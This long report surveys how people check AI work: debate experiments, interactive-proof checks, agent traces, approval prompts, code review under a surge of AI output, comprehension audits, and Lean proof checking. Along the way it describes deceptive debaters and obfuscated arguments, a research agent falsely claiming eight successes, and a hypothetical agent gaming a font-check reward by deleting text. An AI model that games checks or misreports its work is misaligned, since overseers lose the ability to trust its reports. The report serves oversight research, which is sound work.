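Two more recent experiments measured people's accuracy before and after AI help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Carro's team used little-known developments in science and technology, such as research on mirror life, and had about half the judges start with a mistaken belief about the topic. The team's debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each made three statements of up to 100 words.

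| Topic | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Consultancy, in which a judge hears from a single adviser, lowered accuracy most among people who started out well informed. Among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy, while debate raised it from 64.2% to 71.1%.

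The 16-point gain in the science experiment is less impressive than it looks. The people who saw debates happened to start well below those who saw an adviser and finished only 9 points above them. Their final accuracy of 57.6% was also not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Some verdicts were more accurate than others, though. In Carro and colleagues' combined data from debates with human judges, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time. When small groups voted after a debate, and confident members' votes counted for more, the groups were right 65.3% of the time. Letting members discuss the debate before voting did not make the groups more accurate.

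Debate also didn't help Jain's fact-checkers. One group saw two versions of the AI rater's full output, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This didn't mislead people as the single version had, but the group did significantly worse than people who saw only quotations.

### Debates with model judges

In the experiments with hidden texts, some of the benefit came from debaters quoting passages that the judge could not otherwise see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without this advantage. All the judges were models, so the results don't show how well people would do, but they give a clearer idea of when a critic is useful.

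A model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, decided whether the solution was right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended the solution and there was no critic.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of debater and judge, scoring the judges on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions. Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before.

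Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's points. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge without a critic worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in 16% to 31%, and mostly summarised what the critic had written. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are easy to test before using a critic.

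Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than from later rounds of argument. For tasks like these, one independent critique may help verifiers as much as a whole debate and take less time to read.

Carro's team also tried models as judges. When they assigned the judges no starting beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

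### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate depends on the honest debater being able to show the judge where a false argument goes wrong. An obfuscated argument prevents this by supporting a false claim with so many plausible steps that neither debater can find the bad one. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to point to a specific error, and will lose if the judge expects one.

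In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate as an answer. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims. The estimator only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true, not find the flaw. The prover can then dispute an estimate, and the two debate that smaller claim in the same way.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and needs all of them to be right. The estimator finds nothing wrong with any step but gives each a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the judge has good reason to doubt the conclusion. To defend the argument, the prover has to show that particular estimates are too low, which is difficult if the prover can't locate the flaw either.

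In the same calculation, if the correct probability for each step were 99.9% instead of 99%, the conclusion would be about 90% likely. An honest prover with a long argument could therefore lose because of very small errors in the estimates. The theoretical guarantee avoids this by assuming that true claims have stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on such small differences. It is uncertain whether arguments about real questions are usually that stable.

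### Checking a claim by asking for details

A verifier facing a long argument can also ask for selected details and check those. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when these checks are enough to justify accepting a claim. They borrow from interactive proofs in computer science, where a powerful prover must convince a much weaker verifier by answering questions.

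In the main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker's sessions overlap. The organiser then draws one requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant entries. If the draw concerns a speaker called Lee, whose keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and whose panel starts at 10:15, the organiser rejects the schedule because the sessions overlap. If the entries meet the requirement and match the original records, the organiser draws again, and accepts the schedule after gathering a set amount of evidence.

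Two bounds describe how each round can go wrong for a false claim:

- **q** is the highest chance that the claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
- **1 − c** is the highest chance that the person carries out the check incorrectly, so c is the lowest chance that they get it right.

A false claim then passes one round with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q)

This assumes the worst case, in which a false claim passes every time the person makes a mistake. If the bounds are the same in each round, the chance that a false claim passes n rounds is at most this number raised to the nth power.

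A true claim can also fail, either because the model doesn't supply what the person asked for or because the person misreads it. A true claim passes all n rounds with probability at least (ac)^n if the model answers adequately with probability at least a. Each extra round makes a false claim less likely to pass but also lowers this bound for true claims.

Suppose a model has multiplied two large grids of numbers. A randomized calculation that is much shorter than redoing the multiplication catches a wrong result at least half the time, so q is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues use this example and assume reliabilities close to 99%. If c and a are both exactly 0.99, a false result passes one round with probability at most 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, and a true one passes with probability at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.980.

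| Rounds | Highest chance of accepting a false result | Lowest chance of accepting a true result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.3% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 81.8% |

If the verifier wants to accept at most 5% of false results and at least 90% of true ones, only five rounds will guarantee both. Redoing the whole multiplication would catch every error if the person made no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person would do the whole multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, which leaves up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a false result. Under that assumption, five short checks give a better guarantee against false acceptance than one complete check. But when they halve the assumed difficulty of the complete check, it also meets both targets.

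Unlike the votes of several verifiers, the rounds don't have to be independent, because each bound has to hold whatever happened in earlier rounds. This makes the bounds hard to justify for real people. Someone who reads 99% of entries correctly but always misreads times after midnight does not have a c of 0.99 when the conflict is at 1 a.m. A model could also give accurate answers in a form that makes mistakes more likely.

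The guarantee is of little use when each check has only a small chance of finding the error. If a schedule breaks one of its 100 requirements, a random draw picks the broken one 1% of the time, so q is 0.99. If the organiser checks correctly 90% of the time, it takes 332 checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. By then, the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is practically zero. Checking all 100 requirements once would be far more sensible.

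Follow-up questions alone provide no guarantee, because the model's answers can steer the verifier away from the problem. The organiser can still investigate anything suspicious, as long as random draws continue at a rate fixed in advance. The method also needs a claim that is definitely true or false and evidence that a person can check. It can't certify that an essay is good or that a program behaves correctly on every input.

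Nobody has tested whether people can do such checks as reliably as the analysis requires. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments but disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a model played the verifier and asked whatever questions it chose, without the prescribed checks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, a stronger model instructed to be convincing defended wrong answers, and the verifier accepted 9.1% of them. On a harder set, the stronger model tried to answer correctly. The same verifier accepted 32.1% of that model's wrong first answers and 25.0% of its right ones, so acceptance was no sign that an answer was correct.

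## Reviewing code and the work of AI agents

A verifier can read a suggested label at a glance, but an agent planning a trip may visit dozens of web pages before it answers, and a coding agent can change hundreds of lines across many files. People rarely have time to review all of this, so they must choose what to inspect, and they will miss any error in the parts they skip.

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and gets one wrong. A verifier inspects 10 steps at random and recognises a mistake in an inspected step 80% of the time. The verifier has a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8) of catching the mistake, and perfect judgment would raise that to just 20%. Choosing the right steps to inspect would help far more, so the way the agent presents its work matters a lot.

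### Following what an agent did

Agents usually produce a trace, a record of their steps with explanations and often screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of whether traces help people find mistakes. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

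In the first study, participants ran the agent on three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. One of nine attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers. The third task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common problem, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

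The agent also made assumptions without mentioning them. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less for aquarium tickets. Only two participants realised this, one because the agent happened to ask and the other because they were watching at the right moment. On a different museum's website, the agent consistently assumed that the user was a resident. The assumption seems to have depended on page layout, since that site listed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's required visitors to tick a box to claim residency.

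An agent's silent assumptions are hard to catch because its trace lists what it did, so a choice it never considered doesn't appear. The right choice may also differ between families, and only the user can know which one suits theirs. Participants liked the agent asking questions, but an agent that asked about every small choice would be exhausting to use.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. Participants used each kind to judge three finished answers, two of which were wrong.

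| Summary | What it showed | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | A short written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows little except the process, and an agent can misread a page even while following a sensible plan.

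The third study tested a new interface built around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the assumptions, and linked both to the relevant parts of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

When participants correctly rejected an answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the gain in accuracy came from false alarms, which fell from two to none. Participants' average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a 7-point scale.

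The green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. With only 12 participants, these estimates are imprecise. The catch rates may also be higher than in everyday use, because participants could open a browser and redo the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't normally do this.

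### Asking before each action

Reviewing a trace comes too late if the agent has already deleted the wrong files. Many agents therefore stop before certain actions and ask the user to approve or refuse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files. After many prompts, people tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

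Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, because a perfect verifier would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

Anthropic also measured the catch rate directly by seeding an error. Its 1,053 paid testers knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

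The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the practice environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Low stakes alone don't explain the decline during sessions, because the stakes stayed the same. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest, which could account for some of the decline. Anthropic published the results in support of making an automated check the default for individual and team plans, which it did in August 2026. That check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

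People push back much more when Claude shows them a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Many of these rejections probably reflect a change of preference, so 39% isn't the rate at which people catch errors. But users are well placed to judge whether a plan is what they want, and they have to decide only once instead of dozens of times.

Most prompts give people much less to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of prompt designs, found that the usual prompt in commercial products is a raw command on a single line. Some designs preview file changes or explain why an action might be risky. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 user reports, including 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run a setup script, for instance, may look routine, but the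 user is approving everything inside the script without seeing it.

Treating a long run of approvals as a sign of trust is also risky. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, points out that people may keep approving out of habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. It suggests that approval prompts should show whether the user could undo the action. Even users who check each command carefully can miss that an agent is doing more than the task called for, because it can do so while staying within its permissions.

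### When changes arrive faster than people can read them

Suppose agents submit 40 code changes a day to a team that can properly read 25. The backlog grows by 15 a day, so after 20 working days, 300 changes are waiting. If the team reviews them in order, a new change will wait 12 working days. To keep up by hiring, the team would need to expand its capacity by 60%.

If the team can't expand, it has to shorten its reviews, leave some changes unread or accept fewer submissions. Suppose the 25 proper reviews take ten hours, or 24 minutes each. Reviewing all 40 changes in the same time would leave 15 minutes for each. Or the team could keep its 24-minute reviews and let 15 changes a day through unreviewed.

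Whether the team should review 25 of the 40 changes properly or all of them briefly depends on how quickly the catch rate falls as reviews get shorter. Suppose a proper review catches 60% of faulty changes. If the team picks the 25 at random, it catches 0.625 × 60%, or 37.5%, of the faulty ones. Short reviews of all 40 are better only if they catch more than that. If the team can pick the riskiest changes, so that the 25 include 80% of the faulty ones, it catches 48%.

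A team whose capacity only matches the average number of submissions will also build up a backlog. Some days bring more than 25 changes and some fewer, and reviewers can't save the spare time from a quiet day for a busy one.

### What happened when a company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, and merging adds it to the main version.

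The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and by then AI had written about 90% of them. Their median size grew from 35 lines to 61. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
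|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review with at least one written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

Because volume grew and coverage fell, roughly nine times as many pull requests went without any human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled most of the extra work by approving without comment. A reviewer may read a good change closely and have nothing to add, but with twice as many changes to read, and larger ones, people probably gave each one less attention.

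At first the company's review queue got longer, and the slowest tenth of changes took nearly 66 hours or more from first commit (a saved set of edits) to merging. This figure fell in 2026 because more changes were merged without waiting for a reviewer, not because reviewers had become faster. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours, compared with 63 before the surge.

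He and colleagues can't say exactly how much of the doubling came from AI. In their main estimate, adopting and using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across the whole company at once, and AI may or may not have caused it. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a strong push from management, so other companies may see smaller gains.

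Public projects show some of the same decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By mid-2026, the number of reviewer comments per thousand lines of changed code had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with visible signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. AI may write wordier code, which would lower the rate even if reviewers checked each change just as carefully. Among pull requests with no sign of AI use, the share that got a human review held steady at about 80%, excluding accounts that submitted changes in bulk.

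### Do few reverts mean good reviews?

Developers sometimes revert a merged change, meaning they undo it. If lighter review had let many more bad changes through, reverts should have become more common. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence of how well people were reviewing.

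Suppose 10% of submitted changes are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of them. The faulty changes that get through make up 4% of all submissions. If a better model halves the share of faulty changes to 5% but reviewers catch only 20% of them, the figure is still 4%. The revert rate would stay about the same even though the reviewers' catch rate had fallen by two-thirds.

Revert counts also include only faults that someone notices, traces to a particular change and decides to undo. Developers often write a fix instead. He and colleagues estimate that AI use, at April 2026 levels, multiplied a developer's bug-fix pull requests by 2.6 and all pull requests by 1.8. They couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. A security problem that surfaces slowly, or code that is hard to maintain, might not lead to a revert for years, if ever.

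A company that wants to know how well its reviewers are doing needs to measure their catch rate, for example with seeded errors. A sharp rise in reverts would still be a warning sign.

### More code, but far fewer extra releases

A merged change has no effect on users until the developers release it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of the extra output from AI is released. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who might be using AI privately.

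Developers who used every kind of tool in the study, including agents that work unattended, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, but the gains were much smaller at each later stage. They made 180% more commits, worked on 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak-link" model, in which the later stages still depend on human work such as reviewing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output is

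output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling both doubles output, while doubling code alone raises it to 1.21. With human effort still at 1, unlimited code would raise output only to 1.26.

The estimate of 0.25 comes from fitting the model to the shrinking gains, so it isn't separate evidence that human work caused them to shrink. The model also doesn't distinguish review from other human work, such as testing the software and deciding what is worth releasing. Faster review might not have led to more useful software anyway, since the number of new apps in four large app stores generally rose but total use of new apps did not.

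The company in He's study seems to have avoided a review bottleneck at the merging stage, since it kept merging most of its pull requests, but it did so partly by reviewing them less. A team that judges its review process only by how much it merges would count this as a success.

### When a signature makes a result look checked

A person's approval can also make work seem more reliable than it is. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that carry out parts of the research process, from proposing hypotheses to writing papers. Almost all of these systems hand their work to a person at some point, such as a scientist who approves a hypothesis or signs off on code. Ding and colleagues warn that this handoff can make an unchecked result look as if a person has verified it.

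A signature records a decision but not what the person examined. If a system stores only "approved", a result someone checked for two days looks the same as one someone approved after reading only the summary. In one audit that the survey describes, a research agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although none had been verified. If a scientist had trusted those claims and signed them, all eight unverified results would have been recorded as approved.

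Even a conscientious reviewer may lack the information needed to find a fault. The survey cites an experiment in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on what its programs visibly did. The agent never completed a full task, because many different bugs can produce the same visible failure. It made progress again once the feedback included information about the code. People who check published research face a similar obstacle. Of the 24 working systems in the survey, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

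Ding and colleagues base their warning on research into human judgment and on particular failures. They didn't measure how often scientists sign off on results without checking them. An approval would be more informative if the scientist stated which parts they inspected, what evidence they compared them with and what they left unchecked.

### Testing whether people understand the work

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield want AI companies to test the people who sign off. They worry that staff are losing track of research and code that AI has written for them. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who admits he barely looks at raw code any more. They also cite a randomised experiment in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well than those who didn't, and were not significantly faster.

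Their proposal is the comprehension audit, in which independent experts question staff about work that the staff are responsible for. It has six stages:

1. Auditors join the company for an extended period and learn how its systems work.
2. They follow the research as it happens, including signs that people are paying less attention to it.
3. They choose particular pieces of work to audit, some at random and some because of those signs.
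4. They study each piece and question the people responsible for it.
5. The company acts on the result or appeals to a review board.
6. The auditors and the board look for trends and revise the standards.

A piece of work might be an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. It could include hundreds of agent runs, but the people who directed it and accepted the results are responsible for all of it.

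The main meeting resembles an oral examination and lasts up to about 90 minutes. Staff get little notice, so that they can't learn the material just for it. They may use AI to find and display parts of the work but not to answer the questions. For every important aspect, at least one person has to show that they understood it when the team approved the work. They have to understand the design, the code's behaviour and the reasons for major decisions thoroughly, and know the results well. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody can.

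The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less critical areas and sets a deadline for closing them. One critical gap, or a general lack of understanding in an important area, is enough for a failure. The company must then pause development of that work and any release that depends on it, including releases for internal use, until the staff can show they understand it. After repeated failures, the whole unit would have its authority to release anything suspended and would have to withdraw affected releases.

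This gives the company a definite point at which to slow down. Companies already publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said at what level it would impose limits.

### What the audits would cost and whether they would work

As with random samples of outputs, the number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If a tenth would fail, 22 audits have a 90% chance and 44 have a 99% chance. If a tenth would fail but auditors recognise only half of the failures, they need 45 audits instead of 22 for a 90% chance.

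Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month trial with 22 audits and no binding consequences. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, excluding the initial training and arrangements for access. That is about 52 hours per audit, including about seven hours of staff time. The estimate doesn't include pauses after failures, which could be the largest burden of the full scheme. In a close race between companies, even a short pause might hurt a company, so managers would have a reason to press for easier audits.

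Auditors who depend on a company for income or access may hesitate to fail it, so Bodkin and colleagues would prefer auditors whom the company can't choose, working under rules that also apply to its competitors. A failed audit would not affect anyone's performance review, so that staff would have less reason to hide gaps. How well this would work is uncertain, because colleagues would still know whose project had held up a release.

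Another objection is that companies could have AI systems review the work instead. Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as an additional safeguard but argue that it can't replace human understanding until someone has made a strong case that it is safe. This may not persuade people who doubt that humans can keep up, because requiring staff to understand the work doesn't enable them to do so. If staff can't understand AI-written research as fast as it arrives, the audits would force the company to slow down, as Bodkin and colleagues intend.

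A pass also wouldn't show that the work is right, because the proposed grading rules don't count errors of scientific judgment as failures of comprehension. A team could explain every detail of a badly designed experiment and pass, so the company would still need reviewers to look for mistakes.

Nobody has yet tried the audits at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if a trial found few gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work well or the auditors were bad at spotting ignorance. Researchers could check by including some people who had read only a summary of the project, without telling the auditors who they were. If those people passed as easily as the project's own staff, the audit would be a poor measure of understanding.

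## Checking tests, rubrics and formal statements instead of outputs

When a team can't read every output, it can have a machine check each one against a specification and have people check the specification. For example, if agents write 1,000 versions of a sorting program and the team runs the same tests on all of them, people have to read only the tests and perhaps a few of the programs.

How far checking a specification can replace reading the outputs depends on the kind of specification. A proof checker checks every step of a mathematical proof by fixed rules. Software tests also give definite results, but only for the behavior they cover. An AI verifier grading against a rubric has to interpret each criterion, so people need to check its verdicts as well as the rubric.

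### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter how long the proof is or who wrote it.

People still have to decide whether the formal statement says what they meant. Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many such pairs and writes:

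*For every number N, there is a number p larger than N such that, if p is prime, then p + 2 is prime.*

In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The proof can therefore choose any even number larger than both N and 2 as p. Since p isn't prime, the statement holds, and Lean would accept the proof even though it has nothing to do with twin primes. The intended statement needs "p is prime and p + 2 is prime".

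Definitions can cause the same trouble. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both numbers are declared as natural numbers, which can't be negative. A reader who assumes ordinary subtraction may misunderstand a theorem that subtracts natural numbers.

People also need to check what a proof assumes. In Lean, an author can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", or add new axioms. Most proofs rely on three standard axioms, and a one-line command lists the axioms a theorem uses. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the command is worth running. The security company wrote a bogus proof of a few lines that Lean marked as correct. The proof used a function that extracts part of a text. In one extreme case, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled program returned the whole original. Together, these results implied that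 an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything can be proved.

The bogus proof used an option that accepts the results of compiled code without checking them, so the kernel wasn't at fault. The list of axioms showed this as a fourth entry. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days, but a reader who had looked only for the tick mark would have missed it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

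Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took a year to repair. The proof published in 1995 was 129 pages long.

In August 2026, Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days, largely by themselves, and produced 13 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 450 days. Excluding boilerplate, about 7% of the lines came from failed early attempts, but they don't weaken the result.

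People had to read very little of the formalization to trust the theorem. The theorem's statement is short and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. A comparison program confirmed that it matched the statement in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof.

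Some mistakes in a formal statement show up when the proof fails. If the statement had allowed zero, it would have been false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Claude could not have proved it. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof still succeeds.

Claude's proof also depends on thousands of definitions and intermediate theorems about more advanced objects. If one of these definitions were unusual, Fermat's Last Theorem would still hold, because the kernel checked that it follows. But a mathematician who wants to use an intermediate theorem elsewhere has to read the definitions used in its statement. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, expects people to build on such work.

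### The matrix multiplication exponent

OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication needed more careful reading, because its statement depends on what counts as an algorithm. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the obvious way takes about n³ operations, and the exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. Many researchers expected it to be 2, but in November 2026 OpenAI proved that it is 9/4.

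The Lean proof runs to more than 250,000 lines, but a short file contains the theorem and the definitions behind it. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains what the file defines:

- A program may use constants, the matrix entries, addition, subtraction and multiplication.
- Each operation costs one unit.
- The results must equal the matrix product exactly, whatever the entries are.
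- The exponent is the limit of how slowly the cost can grow with n.

Part of the theorem is a lower bound, meaning that no program can do better. A definition that left out some legitimate programs would make this bound easier to prove and less meaningful. The file leaves out division, which OpenAI's paper allows. This omission is harmless for infinite number systems such as the fractions, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change the exponent for them. A specialist would know this, but a reader couldn't learn it from the Lean check. The paper also gives a minimum for every matrix size, n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

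A lower bound can also be true without applying to anything. For example, "Every circuit that does this task needs at least a million parts" is true if the definitions allow no circuit that does the task. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), Go Check Yourself ruled out this problem for a lower bound in the same OpenAI paper, on circuits that test whether all the items in a list are different. It did so by constructing a working circuit for every list size. It also rebuilt OpenAI's Lean proof, and two independent checkers accepted it.

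After Lean confirms that a theorem is true, people still have to work out why it matters. Two outside specialists pointed out that the circuit result gives a lower bound on ordinary circuits that grows faster than the length of the list, a kind of bound researchers had sought for decades. Nobody at OpenAI had noticed this, according to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026).

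Understanding a checked proof can take much longer than trusting it. OpenAI proved a result in quantum computing that built on Henry Yuen's work. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that the result was correct because of the Lean version, but he expected to need some time to digest it. Other researchers write explanations, as Shpilka (2026) did in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* for the faster matrix multiplication method that OpenAI had published in October.

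Without a formal proof, people have to check the argument itself. In October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that it hadn't formalised, after a sign error was found.

### Papers that their authors may not understand

Because AI can write proofs, people can now submit important papers without understanding them. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has changed its rules for 2027 in response. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* raises the concern that such authors could not answer basic questions about their own talks. It also predicts a flood of submissions. The previous two conferences received about 800 papers each, and STOC lists 1,665 for 2027. The programme committee has 99 members, so if three of them read each paper, each member would read about 50. Outside reviewers do some of that work.

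No author may appear on more than five submissions. All authors must be human, and STOC holds them responsible for the work. Submissions carry the authors' names and are public, partly so that reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality. Authors may also use AI but must disclose any substantial use.

Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

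A recorded talk is fairly weak evidence that authors understand their paper, because they can rehearse it or learn a script that a model wrote, and nobody interrupts with questions. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would be harder to pass, because staff would face live questions at short notice. But each audit takes about 52 hours, which is impractical for 1,665 papers. STOC describes its rules as experiments, and the committee won't announce its decisions until February 2027.

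### Using tests as rewards

Most software has no formal statement of everything it should do, so developers rely on tests. They also use tests to train models. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and the score becomes the reward, without a human verdict or a reward model.

In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate a desktop computer this way. One task was to change the style of all the text in a document. If the change is to a new font, the checking program opens the saved file when the agent finishes and collects every font the text uses. It returns 1 if the only font is the right one, and 0 otherwise.

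The agent makes eight attempts at each task, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two attempts pass, the average is 0.25. The passing attempts are 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below, so training makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards are identical and the agent learns nothing from them.

An agent could pass this font check without doing the task by deleting all the text except one line and putting that line in the right font. The program would then find only the right font and return 1. Lv and colleagues don't report that their agents did this, but if an agent found this trick, training would reinforce it, just as it reinforces errors that human verifiers miss.

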